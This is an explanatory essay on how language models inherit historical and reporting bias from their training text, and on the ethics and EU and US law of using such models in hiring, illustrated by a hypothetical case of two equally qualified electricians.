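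In machine learning, a "representative" dataset may match the proportions of a population or contain equal numbers from every group. A dataset can't do both when the groups differ in size. Chasalow and Levy point out that "representation bias" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that a sample has the wrong proportions, or that a small group has too few examples even though the proportions are right.

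A corpus could represent the text that people wrote, the people who lived, or the conditions that would have held without the injustice. A faithful sample of American law reports from 1890 would show almost only men arguing and judging cases, while a faithful sample of the profession would include women, who were 208 of its 89,600 members. No archive records how many women would have practised if courts and law schools had always admitted them on equal terms. A corpus can therefore match the law reports perfectly and still misrepresent the profession, and even a perfect match to the profession would preserve the effects of excluding women.

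In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the same premium as white customers but paid only two thirds of the benefit. They defended this with the 1870 census and other data, which showed higher death rates among Black Americans, and claimed that the difference was permanent. Activists, who won laws against the practice in several Northern states, argued that death rates recorded so soon after slavery couldn't predict future rates, and that equal treatment was a right whatever the rates were. A larger or more careful census would not have refuted either argument.

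### What the training objective rewards

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the model's average surprise at the text that actually follows. If p is the distribution of next words in the text and q is the model's prediction, then:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

H(p), the entropy of the text, is the surprise that remains even for a perfect predictor, because the same opening can continue in different ways. D(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise that comes from predicting q when the text follows p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Training can't change the entropy of the text, so it can reduce the total only by bringing the model's proportions closer to those of the text.

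Suppose a corpus contains many passages about a surgeon in which nothing before the pronoun reveals the surgeon's sex, and the pronoun is "he" in 95% of them. If the model gives "he" a probability of 0.95, the surprise is 0.074 bits when "he" follows and 4.32 bits when "she" does, for an average of about 0.29 bits. The table compares this average with those for other predictions.

| Predicted ratio of "he" to "she" | Average cost in bits | Part of the cost that training could remove |
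| --- | --- | --- |
| 50:50 | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| 80:20 | 0.422 | 0.136 |
| 95:5 | 0.286 | 0 |
| 99:1 | 0.346 | 0.060 |

Predicting men and women equally often gives a cross-entropy loss more than three times as high as matching the text, so training pushes the model from 50:50 towards 95:5. Exaggerating the text's ratio also raises the loss, as the last row shows. Cross-entropy alone doesn't push a model beyond the ratio in its corpus, so outputs more skewed than the corpus need another explanation.

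More data of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but leaves the gap between "he" and "she" at about 90 percentage points. With 100 passages, chance could put the observed share of "he" anywhere from 91 to 99 percent. With 10,000 passages, the range shrinks to between 94.6 and 95.4 percent, and with a million it is narrower than a tenth of a percentage point.

This argument describes an ideal model. Real models have limited capacity and apply what they learn in one context to others, so they may only approximate the ratio. But better training on the same text brings them closer to it. This fits Biderman and colleagues' suggestion that larger models learn the correlations in their corpus, including stereotypes, more thoroughly.

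### Old and new text in one corpus

Most corpora mix text from different periods. Suppose 30 percent of the passages about surgeons come from a period when the ratio of "he" to "she" was 95:5, and 70 percent come from a later period when it was 60:40. The share of "he" in the whole corpus is then 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5 percent. When nothing in a passage indicates its date, a model's best prediction is 70.5:29.5, which matches neither period. Including the older text lowers the share of "she" from the later period's 40 percent to 29.5 percent.

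Spelling and vocabulary usually give clues to a passage's age. Suppose an old-fashioned phrase occurs in 20 percent of older passages and 1 percent of newer ones. In a corpus of 300 older and 700 newer passages, 60 older ones and 7 newer ones will contain it. After that phrase, the best prediction is about 91:9, close to the older ratio. A user who writes in an old-fashioned style, or asks for a story set long ago, could get more of the older pattern than the overall ratio suggests.

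Using such clues lowers a model's training loss. A model that predicts 70.5:29.5 everywhere has a loss of about 0.88 bits per pronoun, while one that could always identify the period would have a loss of about 0.77. It is uncertain how much real models use these clues. In tests by Underwood and colleagues, a model trained on the modern web often failed to favour genuine period answers, so it probably doesn't separate old text from new as reliably as this calculation assumes.

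Deleting all the older passages would bring the ratio only to 60:40. If the newer text describes surgeons who trained when hospitals preferred men, that ratio also partly reflects the older injustice.

### What people leave unwritten

The surgeon example takes the text as given, but text differs from the world it describes. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) used the term "reporting bias" for the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time". Phrases for plane crashes were more than twice as common as phrases for motorcycle crashes, although in 2006 the United States had 83 plane crashes and more than 101,000 motorcycle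 crashes.

A perfectly representative sample of everything ever written would still give a distorted picture of the world, because how often people write about something doesn't match how common it is. Gordon and Van Durme explain this partly with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as their listeners need and no more. People rarely mention that a man has two legs, for example, because everyone assumes it. Writers also choose what they think will interest readers, which varies by genre.

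Gaps in what people wrote down can severely distort a model's knowledge of history. Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it had information only about famous people from that time. A language model could make the same mistake about groups whom law or custom confined to farm labour or domestic service, since few writers thought their ordinary days worth recording.

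Reporting bias can also make a rare case look common. A newspaper in 1895 had more reason to write about a woman lawyer than about another male lawyer, so women lawyers probably received more coverage per person than men did. Because the bias can run in either direction, a developer can't correct for it by shifting every ratio the same way.

### Whether larger models overcome reporting bias

Early neural language models made the distortion worse in some respects. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) compared three models' scores with estimates of how often people do various things in a lifetime. The models gave some probability to actions that people rarely mention, but overall their scores were further from reality than raw phrase counts. They overestimated rare events such as dying, even compared with how often they appear in text. RoBERTa, which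 was trained on web text, overestimated newsworthy events such as being murdered or arrested. BERT overestimated dying, perhaps because its training data included Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people.

Larger models did better on at least one kind of fact that text often leaves out, the usual colours of objects. In the Google Books corpus, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" because people seldom mention the expected colour. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colours of 521 objects and scored their answers against human judgements. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) had collected those judgements to avoid relying on text. For objects with one usual colour, picking the colour that most often precedes the object's name in Google Books was right 44 percent of the time. After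 five worked examples, the largest version of GPT-3 was right 82 percent of the time and Google's PaLM 81 percent. As PaLM grew, its answers also moved slightly away from the phrase counts and towards human judgement.

A model can do this because text contains indirect evidence of what people take for granted. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "Both my legs hurt", which implies that people normally have two legs, and "The tree had no branches", which implies that trees usually have them. Liu and colleagues add that the models may have learned the usual colour from longer passages that state it, which a count of two- and three-word phrases would miss.

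The same inference applies to social facts. A writer who specifies "a woman surgeon" implies that surgeons are usually men. A model that handles such phrases well will better estimate what writers expected, which may include their prejudices. Overcoming reporting bias can bring a model closer to the world as it was, or as people believed it to be, but it can't show what the world would have been like without discrimination.

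Scale has been less effective for images. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that learn from pictures and their captions. People writing captions rarely count objects, describe their positions, mention what is absent or place a scene before or after an event. The researchers estimated that only 0.1 percent of the captions in LAION, a collection of two billion image–text pairs, described spatial relations visible in the picture. They then compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP that differed in model size and amount of training data. Greater scale improved counting, but far too slowly to reach human accuracy, and it did little or nothing for the other skills. Adding captions translated from other languages did not help, because speakers of those languages leave out much the same things.

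Some commercial models from 2024 scored above 95 percent on the spatial questions, but their makers did not disclose the training data, so Kamath and colleagues can't tell whether scale or better captions produced the high scores. Their results show that scale alone does not fix weak visual skills in one family of models, but they did not study prejudice.

### Tests on jobs, age and gender

Several recent studies have compared model output with statistics about people. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to invent people for simulated group chats, then sorted the invented people by occupation. They compared the results with international estimates of employment in 2023 and with how often job titles from each category appear in Google Books. In the table below, elementary occupations are jobs such as cleaning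 and labouring.

| Type of work | Share of the world's workers | Share of job mentions in books | Share of the models' invented people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professionals | 10.4% | 52.2% | 26.6–62.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | 13.6% | Up to 13.5% |
| Farming, forestry, fishing and elementary occupations | 40.2% | 1.7% | 0.7–6.4% |

The models' figures for manual work are much closer to its share in books than to its share of the workforce. Bian and colleagues conclude that the models inherited reporting bias from their training text. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because Google Books is only a stand-in for training corpora that mostly come from the web. Post-training could also have taught the models to invent people with prestigious jobs. And someone asked to invent participants for a chat might reasonably choose a mix of jobs that doesn't match the world's workforce.

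Age is a clearer case of the record differing from the people it depicts. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found no systematic age difference between men and women in the American workforce, although individual professions such as law do have one. Yet women appeared younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. In sales, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google Images showed the men as older. Nine language models trained on internet text also associated women with youth. In GPT-2 Large, the more strongly a social category was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87.

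On the film database IMDb, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men when photographed, according to their true birth dates. The photographs were accurate, and the age gap came from which people the site pictured and when. Checking each item in a corpus for errors would not find this kind of distortion.

Models can also, unexpectedly, overrepresent women relative to the workforce. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied OLMo 3, an open model with published training data. They asked the version that had only been pretrained to write stories about workers, giving each worker's job and education but not their gender, and used another model to classify the gender of the person in each story. For nearly all of the 84 occupations, women made up a larger share of workers in the stories than in American labour statistics.

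Gadhia and colleagues compared the stories with the workforce but did not count how often the pretraining text describes workers in each job as women, so this result does not show that the text had the same skew. The wording of the prompts may also have affected the result. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a model trained on text from an unequal society will always underestimate women's share of jobs.

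Gender bias in a model's output also depends on the kind of request. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found that models reproduce a country's gender patterns when asked about them directly, but favour men when they generate media in local languages. A model can thus contain fairly accurate information about people and still underrepresent women in what it writes, which a test made up only of factual questions would miss.

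### Whose views the web contains

Reporting bias concerns what people choose to write. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) focuses more on who writes and whose text survives collection and filtering. It argues that very large web corpora over-represent the views of dominant groups because each step in making a corpus favours people who already have a platform.

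OpenAI chose GPT-2's training pages by following links from the discussion site Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Harassment drives some people off large sites, and in several documented cases Twitter suspended users who had received death threats while the senders kept their accounts. Other groups write where collectors are less likely to look. Some older people discuss age discrimination on personal blogs, which have fewer incoming links than popular sites. For GPT-3, OpenAI then filtered a much larger web collection by keeping pages that resembled Wikipedia, a set of books and the pages linked from Reddit. The filter could apply the preferences of Reddit's users to pages they had never seen.

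Bender and colleagues conclude that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the general population. Their evidence concerns who takes part online and how developers filter text, and they don't measure how common such views are in the data or the population. The general argument that a web corpus is a poor sample of the public is much better supported than this comparison.

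"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes the risk of "value-lock", in which systems built on language models preserve older and less inclusive ways of thinking after society has moved on. Social movements change how people write about events. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, for instance, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and they updated articles on earlier shootings. A model trained before such a change will not reflect it. Movements that receive little press coverage may hardly appear in the corpus, and news organisations tend to ignore peaceful protests in favour of violent ones.

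The leading developers now release new models several times a year, which weakens the argument from 2021, when it seemed unlikely that even large companies could afford to retrain models often enough to keep up. But a new model trained on mostly old text will still change slowly. Suppose writers suddenly began to describe men and women surgeons equally often, and the new passages made up 5 percent of the next corpus. The ratio of 70.5:29.5 from the earlier example would move only to about 69.5:30.5. A model that can recognise recent text could adapt faster, but only in contexts where it has reason to treat the prompt as recent.

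Bender and colleagues propose deciding what to put into a corpus instead of collecting everything and trying to remove the worst of it afterwards. Developers would seek out communities under-represented online, taking inspiration from teachers who use oral histories because written sources over-represent colonial views. They would also collect only as much text as they could document, but in practice developers have mostly built larger corpora.

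### Which remedy reaches which fault

Broader sampling helps when the fault is representation bias. *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models perform unevenly when some groups appear too often or too rarely in their data. Auditors using its method check who is in a dataset, what content it contains, and how the two are associated. The associations matter because a group can appear often enough but mostly in stories about crime. Developers can then rebalance or filter the data.

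More text can also correct errors caused by rarity. If a surname occurs in only 20 passages and one of them mentions a crime, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 25 percent. If 100 of 2,000 passages do, the range is about 4 to 6 percent. The additional text would protect people with uncommon names from accidental associations. But if it all came from newspapers that mainly reported on the group's arrests, the estimate would converge on the rate in those newspapers. Adding text by other writers might change the overall rate. In the study by Bhargava and colleagues, stories from Black news outlets had less about policing than those in the national press.

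Facts that nobody writes down require a different approach. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests adding knowledge that researchers collect directly from people, generating altered examples, or training on images as well as text. It notes that the problem also affects people who depend on language for some information. For example, blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals reflect how little sighted people say about those colours.

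Kamath and colleagues tested whether people include information when asked for it directly, by having them caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from an older dataset, 2 captions mentioned something absent and 2 placed the scene in time. When the instructions asked for these things explicitly, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Asking for one kind of information did not produce the others, so asking directly works only for omissions that someone has already noticed.

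| Remedy | Fault it can correct | What it leaves in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More text from the same sources | Unreliable estimates for rare groups and subjects | The proportions in those sources |
| Text by groups or from places that the corpus lacks | Representation bias, including too much text by outsiders | Inequality that the new text also records |
| Less weight on older text | Patterns stronger in the past than now | Effects of past injustice in recent text |
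| Asking people for facts they usually omit | Reporting bias on the subjects asked about | Omissions that nobody has noticed |
| Changing proportions deliberately | Historical bias in the patterns that are changed | Other patterns, and disagreement about the right proportions |

Including more people's text can also harm them. Chasalow and Levy warn that pursuing representative data can lead to surveillance and exploitation, and that appearing in data doesn't give people control over it. For this reason, some communities have asked for less data collection.

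Only the last remedy in the table is meant to reflect conditions without the injustice, and no sample can supply those conditions because nobody has lived in them. A developer has to choose a target and then change the text or the training to fit it. If someone edited the surgeon passages so that "he" and "she" were equally common, the average loss would be about 2.2 bits for a prediction of 95:5 and 1 bit for 50:50, so the model would learn the new ratio through the same objective by which it had learned the old one. The calculation works for any target ratio, and today's workforce, today's medical graduates and exact equality would each give a different one.

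## Is it discrimination if the learned pattern matches the record?

Suppose the law in some country barred women from licensed electrical work until 1975. Today Anna and Peter apply for the same job with an electrical contractor. They hold the same licence, have worked for the same number of years and got the same mark in the contractor's practical test. The contractor ranks applicants with software built on a language model, which puts Peter first. Nearly every electrician in the model's corpus is a man, as was nearly every electrician in the country for most of the period the corpus covers. If Anna complains, the contractor can answer that the software has merely learned this fact.

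### The accuracy defence

Many of the associations a model learns are true. Caliskan and colleagues found that the link between occupations and gender in web text closely followed women's actual share of each occupation in the United States. A model that portrayed half the electricians of 1960 as women would mislead a student and could not explain why Anna's grandmother never held a licence. Pretraining teaches a model to match the proportions in its text, so a developer who forces those proportions to be equal makes the model a less accurate guide to the text and often to the world.

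Eidelson (2021) argues in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* that if a society gives some groups worse opportunities, their members will on average have worse outcomes. An algorithm that predicted equal outcomes would therefore have to be distorted, unless the supposed disadvantage did no harm. Eidelson also expects unequal errors. An algorithm built to be right as often as possible will more often be too pessimistic about members of a disadvantaged group, because more of them have the features that usually go with a bad outcome. He nevertheless goes on to argue against relying on accurate predictions alone.

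Some philosophers consider accuracy a large part of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes two such views. Brian Hedden argues that a risk score must mean the same thing for every group, so that in each group the event happens to 70 percent of the people who score 70 percent. Benjamin Eva argues that a group's average score should follow the real rate of the event in that group, because it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when they are not. The entry uses airport screening as a reason to doubt that everyone shares Eva's intuition. Airports scan every passenger's bag, though passengers pose different risks, and people tend to regard this as fair.

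Correcting an algorithm's output can also hurt the people the correction is meant to help. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), Mayson describes an experiment in which Richard Berk adjusted American juvenile justice data so that an algorithm would predict rearrests for violent crime at the same rate for Black and white juveniles. The adjusted algorithm missed 92 percent of these rearrests among white juveniles and 98 percent among Black juveniles. Arrests for violence were more common among the Black juveniles in the data, and in most violent crime the offender and victim are of the same race. Mayson therefore argues that the missed cases would leave more Black victims than white ones.

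Without the software, the contractor would still be relying on the past, because a manager who has worked with forty electricians, all of them men, also judges from experience. Mayson compares an algorithm to a clear mirror of past data and human judgement to a cloudy one, and sees no reason to expect less inequality from human judgement.

### What the proportion leaves out

The contractor needs to know how well Anna and Peter would do the job, but the corpus mainly contains evidence about how many electricians were men.

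Suppose a country has 1,000 electricians, 950 men and 50 women, and 90 percent of each group do good work. Then 855 men and 45 women are good electricians, so 95 percent of the good electricians are men, but a male electrician is no more likely to be good than a female one. If software ranks Peter first because "good electrician" usually goes with "he", it is using the share of good electricians who are men in place of the share of male electricians who are good, which is a mistake even by the standard of the accuracy defence.

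A careful defender would reply that the groups may also differ in average skill, perhaps because the old ban left women with less training. Since tests are imperfect, the group average then adds some information even about a person whose mark is known. Economists call acting on this information statistical discrimination. A simple estimate of a person's skill is:

estimated skill = r × test mark + (1 − r) × group average

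Here r is the reliability of the test, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Suppose male applicants average 70 and female applicants 60, and Anna and Peter both scored 75.

| Reliability of the test | Estimate for Peter | Estimate for Anna | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 72.5 | 67.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 74.75 | 74.25 | 0.5 |

So the best forecast can favour Peter even though the two marks are identical. This is the contractor's strongest reply, but it has two weaknesses. The difference between the forecasts shrinks as the evidence about each person improves, so a contractor who wants accuracy could use a better test instead of the applicants' sex. The formula also needs the average skill of the men and of the women who apply with a licence, and a corpus in which most electricians are men doesn't supply those averages.

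The figure could even favour Anna. If employers used to hire women only when they were clearly better than the men, the women in personnel files would outperform the men, and an algorithm trained on those files might rank women higher. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), a theoretical study that tests the slogan in Mayson's title, calls this bias reversal. An algorithm can reverse a bias or inherit it, depending on how past decisions shaped the data and which outcome the algorithm learns to predict. A language model trained on descriptions of electricians, without any measure of their work, has no such outcome to learn from.

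A forecast that leaves out sex can still be less accurate for one sex than the other. Eidelson points out that the best candidates from a disadvantaged group are harder to recognise in advance because they have less in common with other top performers. If most excellent electricians learned the trade from their fathers and Anna learned it at a college, a system that selects people who resemble past successes will tend to miss her.

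### What the record measures

A model can match its data perfectly while the data misrepresent the world. Mayson shows this with the risk-assessment tools that American courts use to estimate whether someone will commit a crime. Most of these tools predict arrest instead, because nobody has a full record of who commits crimes. In FBI figures for 2017, police made arrests for 45.6 percent of reported violent offences and 17.6 percent of property offences. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often. A tool trained on those arrests could predict arrests well and still be wrong about drug use.

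In 2017 the arrest rate for murder and robbery was about seven times as high for Black Americans as for white Americans. Mayson does not assume that policing explains every such disparity, and insists on asking, for each type of crime, whether the data distort the rate of offending or reflect a real difference. If the data are distorted and nobody can correct them, courts should not use them to justify locking people up. If the data are accurate, altering the algorithm only hides the difference, and the authorities should change how they respond to risk, for example by offering support instead of detention.

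A register of electricians' licences from before 1975 lists the people whom the law allowed to work, so it is a poor guide to who could do the work. A woman who did half the wiring in her husband's business would not appear in it. Later records can be wrong in subtler ways. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) gives the example of managers who rate women lower than men for equally good work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes managers who call a woman unreliable for occasional absences that they would overlook in a man. A model trained on reference letters from such managers learns about the managers' standards as well as the employees' work.

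### Hellman's argument

Now suppose all the data are correct. After the ban ended, the country's largest electrical firms kept refusing to take women as apprentices. They turned Anna away, so she trained at a college. People who did apprenticeships at the large firms tend to stay longer in later jobs, and the contractor wants someone who will stay. The software ranks Peter first because he did one of these apprenticeships.

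More accurate data would not help Anna. Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that changes people's lives and is then recorded accurately. She thinks researchers have concentrated on the first problem, and expects the second to matter more as data collection improves.

1. Anna suffered an injustice when the firms refused her because she was a woman.
2. The injustice left her with a disadvantage, the missing apprenticeship.
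3. The contractor takes this disadvantage as a reason to rank her lower.
4. The lower ranking adds to the harm of the original injustice or entrenches it.
5. Someone who acts for such a reason, with such a result, compounds the injustice and bears some responsibility for the added harm.
6. The fact that an action would compound an injustice is a moral reason against it.
7. The contractor therefore has a moral reason not to rank Anna lower on this ground.

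The first four steps describe what happened, and each would need evidence in a real case. The fifth is largely a definition. The sixth makes the main moral claim, and Hellman supports it mainly with examples. In one, a life insurer charges a woman, Amy, more because her partner has abused her. The insurer is right that abused women are more likely to die during the policy. Hellman expects readers to feel that the insurer should still hesitate, because the abuse will now cost Amy money on top of her injuries.

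Unlike the insurer, which uses the abuse itself, the contractor uses only a consequence of past discrimination. Hellman extends the argument with a second example, in which an employer rejects a woman called Aliyah for lacking skills that her unjustly underfunded school never taught her. The school authorities are more to blame, but Hellman thinks the employer bears some responsibility because it chooses the hiring criteria and how much each one counts, knowing that schools are unequal.

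Other reasons can outweigh the one in step 7, and a contractor who needs safe wiring has a very good reason to prefer skilled electricians. Hellman accepts that her principle may make a difference only for people who fall slightly short of their competitors. Anna is Peter's equal in everything except the apprenticeship, so even a weak reason could be decisive in her case. A contractor who doesn't know why Anna lacks an apprenticeship should go by the best available evidence, and the less likely injustice is to be the cause, the weaker the reason.

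Dropping the apprenticeship from the software might not be enough. In another of Hellman's examples, a lender stops relying on income because discrimination has lowered the pay of a Black applicant called Darnell. The lender's new algorithm uses credit history, health and marital status, but workplace discrimination may have affected all of those too. Hellman thinks machine learning could find predictors less affected by injustice, but only if its designers explicitly give it that task.

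### Objections to Hellman

Eidelson argues that using the effects of an injustice doesn't necessarily mean exploiting the injustice itself. He imagines a prison service that gives early release to prisoners who score as low risk for violence on a personality test. One prisoner fails the test but would have passed if he hadn't been abused as a child. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, so the prison service isn't exploiting the abuse. In Eidelson's view, it owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous.

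Amy's insurer seems worse to Eidelson because pricing her abuse like any other risk can express acceptance of the abuse. That explanation doesn't apply to the contractor, since an apprenticeship could predict loyalty even if the firms had always admitted women. It would apply to software that marked Anna down for being a woman on the theory that women have had less training, because that theory is useful only while the effects of the injustice last. Eidelson accepts that Hellman's account of such direct discrimination may survive his criticism.

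In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off explains the examples better, perhaps together with a duty not to involve ourselves in injustice. *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* adds that someone can compound an injustice without showing disrespect, and that in such cases a separate duty of proportionality fully explains what is wrong.

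Changing Anna's case shows how these views differ. Suppose she comes from a rich family and has had an easy life apart from the firms' refusal, while Peter went to an unjustly underfunded school and is much worse off. Hellman's principle still gives the contractor a reason not to count the missing apprenticeship against Anna, but a duty to avoid harming the unjustly worse off would favour Peter. Readers have some reason to side with Hellman if they think Anna still has a complaint of her own, and with Hellman's critics if they don't.

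Hellman replied to Eidelson that their intuitions may differ on this point. Step 6 therefore has little support beyond the examples, and Eidelson's prison case is a serious problem for its broad version. But his criticism does not restore the accuracy defence, because he also thinks accurate selection can be wrong.

Eidelson's own objection is about future effects. Disadvantages that follow race or sex cause harms that the same amount of inequality spread at random would not. If employers expect women to be untrained, fewer women will pay for training, and the expectation will come true. Disadvantage also spreads through families and social networks, and people feel less sympathy for groups they already look down on. Always choosing the best-qualified applicant can keep such a pattern going, even if the employer could predict everyone's performance perfectly. On this view, the contractor's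 reason to hire Anna would be the effect on who becomes an electrician in future, and that reason would be equally strong if the shortage of women had come about innocently.

This account has its own drawbacks. Under it, Anna has no special complaint about how the contractor treated her, since she benefits only because her success would help to break the pattern. The account also depends on results. Eidelson gives the example of a bank that relaxes its lending rules to include more Black borrowers, many of whom then default and lose their homes. If that made the overall pattern worse, his argument would support the stricter rules.

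### The same association in other uses

Anna misses out on a job when the contractor's software acts on the link between electricians and men. A training college could use the same link to decide where to advertise courses for women, and a historian would want a model to have it. Mayson similarly points out that a high risk score does much less damage if it leads to help with housing or treatment than if it leads to jail. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, so anyone assessing its harms has to examine the organisation that uses it.

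In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that the reasons given for studying it were often vague or inconsistent. They recommended that anyone who calls a system's behaviour biased explain why it is harmful, in what ways and to whom.

By this standard, the complaint that "the model associates electricians with men" is incomplete because it doesn't say who loses or how. A complete, testable complaint would be that "the contractor's software ranks women below equally qualified men, who then get the interviews." This standard clarifies disagreements but doesn't resolve them, because Hellman and Eidelson could agree on who loses and how and still disagree about why it matters.

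Some tools for historians depend on keeping associations that would be harmful elsewhere. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 136,302 documents, mostly British, from 1800 to 1875. Masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones in these documents by about five to one, an imbalance the researchers deliberately kept. They argue that a Victorian model without the period's racial and imperial assumptions would be "analytically unusable" for studying how those ideas formed.

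Their evidence is a map of fifty terms connected with civilisation and empire. They made it with t-SNE, which reduces long lists of numbers to points on a flat picture and is designed to keep close neighbours together. In the Victorian model, "progress" appears near "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary". In a modern model, a version of Google's BERT, it appears near "improvement", "invention" and "machine".

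This is weak evidence for a claim about Victorian thought. The layout of a t-SNE map can change with its settings, and the paper presents only one map, without measuring distances or checking whether other words give the same result. BERT also differs from the Victorian model in design and training method, so the contrast could have causes other than the date of the text. More than a third of the documents are parliamentary or legal, and Grigorian and Yaghoobian acknowledge that working-class and colonised people are underrepresented. At best, the map describes how the people who got into print in Britain used the word.

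The experiment also didn't test the main claim, which would have required historians to compare the model with a second Victorian model that had the imperial assumptions removed. The argument is persuasive even without the map, because someone studying how Victorians justified empire needs to see their justifications. Grigorian and Yaghoobian propose such specialised models only for scholars, alongside modern models for everyday use.

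That division is harder to maintain when the contractor and the historian use the same general-purpose model. If the developer removes the model's link between electricians and men, the historian loses accurate information, and the contractor's software may still find the pattern through names or apprenticeships. Controlling what the software may do with applications deals with Anna's problem more directly.

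### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act partly takes that approach, because its strictest rules depend on what a system is for. It classes software for selecting job applicants as high-risk. Article 10 requires the training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the system will be used on.

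A complete and correct set of employment records could satisfy much of this and still reflect the ban on women electricians. But accuracy is not enough, because Article 10 also requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The Act's introductory text notes that bias can be inherent in datasets, "especially when historical data is being used". The Act does not specify what proportions a corrected dataset should have, and it is less clear how Article 10 applies when a company builds recruitment software on another developer's pretrained model. Developers of general-purpose models have a lighter duty to document their training data, including any methods they used to detect bias.

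Anna could not yet rely on Article 10. It was due to apply to recruitment software from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed this to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, the new date is August 2, 2028.

EU equality law applies whether or not an employer uses AI. It prohibits treating an applicant worse because of her sex. It also prohibits an apparently neutral criterion that puts women at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify it as an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different prices on the basis of accurate statistics.

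### The law in the United States

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a version of the accuracy defence in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The city had made its female employees pay more into their pensions than men because women live longer on average. The Court accepted the statistic but ruled against the city, reasoning that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects individuals, and many women do not live as long as the average man. If the contractor's software marks Anna down for being a woman, showing that most electricians are men would not help the contractor.

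Software that never receives an applicant's sex may still respond to her name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one test under which a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait. The name "Anna" would be a proxy for sex under this test. An apprenticeship probably would not, because it may predict how long people stay in a job for reasons unrelated to sex.

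A complaint about the apprenticeship would instead depend on disparate impact, the American term for a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group. Under Title VII, the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Hellman thinks this structure suits her principle because it weighs the harm of carrying an injustice forward against the employer's reasons. She notes that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection has no equivalent rule.

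Courts have only partly supported the duty that Hellman (2017) describes in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*. The paper builds on a 1969 case in which a federal appeals court stopped a company from using a seniority system that kept Black workers out of its better-paid jobs. In 1977, however, the Supreme Court held in *Teamsters v. United States* that Title VII protects genuine seniority systems even when they perpetuate discrimination from before the Act.

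Title VII also limits the remedies. Since 1991 it has prohibited employers from adjusting employment test results by race or sex, so the contractor could not add points to women's scores. It could instead stop counting apprenticeships at firms that had refused women, or give equal credit for college training.

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set out a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive its funding.

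An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so Anna could still bring a disparate-impact claim herself. But she would have to find the evidence without the agency's help, which is difficult when the contractor controls the software and the other applicants' scores. The order also does not affect claims of direct discrimination under *Manhart*.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on January 1, 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in hiring if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It also prohibits them from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups.

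## How can inherited bias be told apart from bias added by design?

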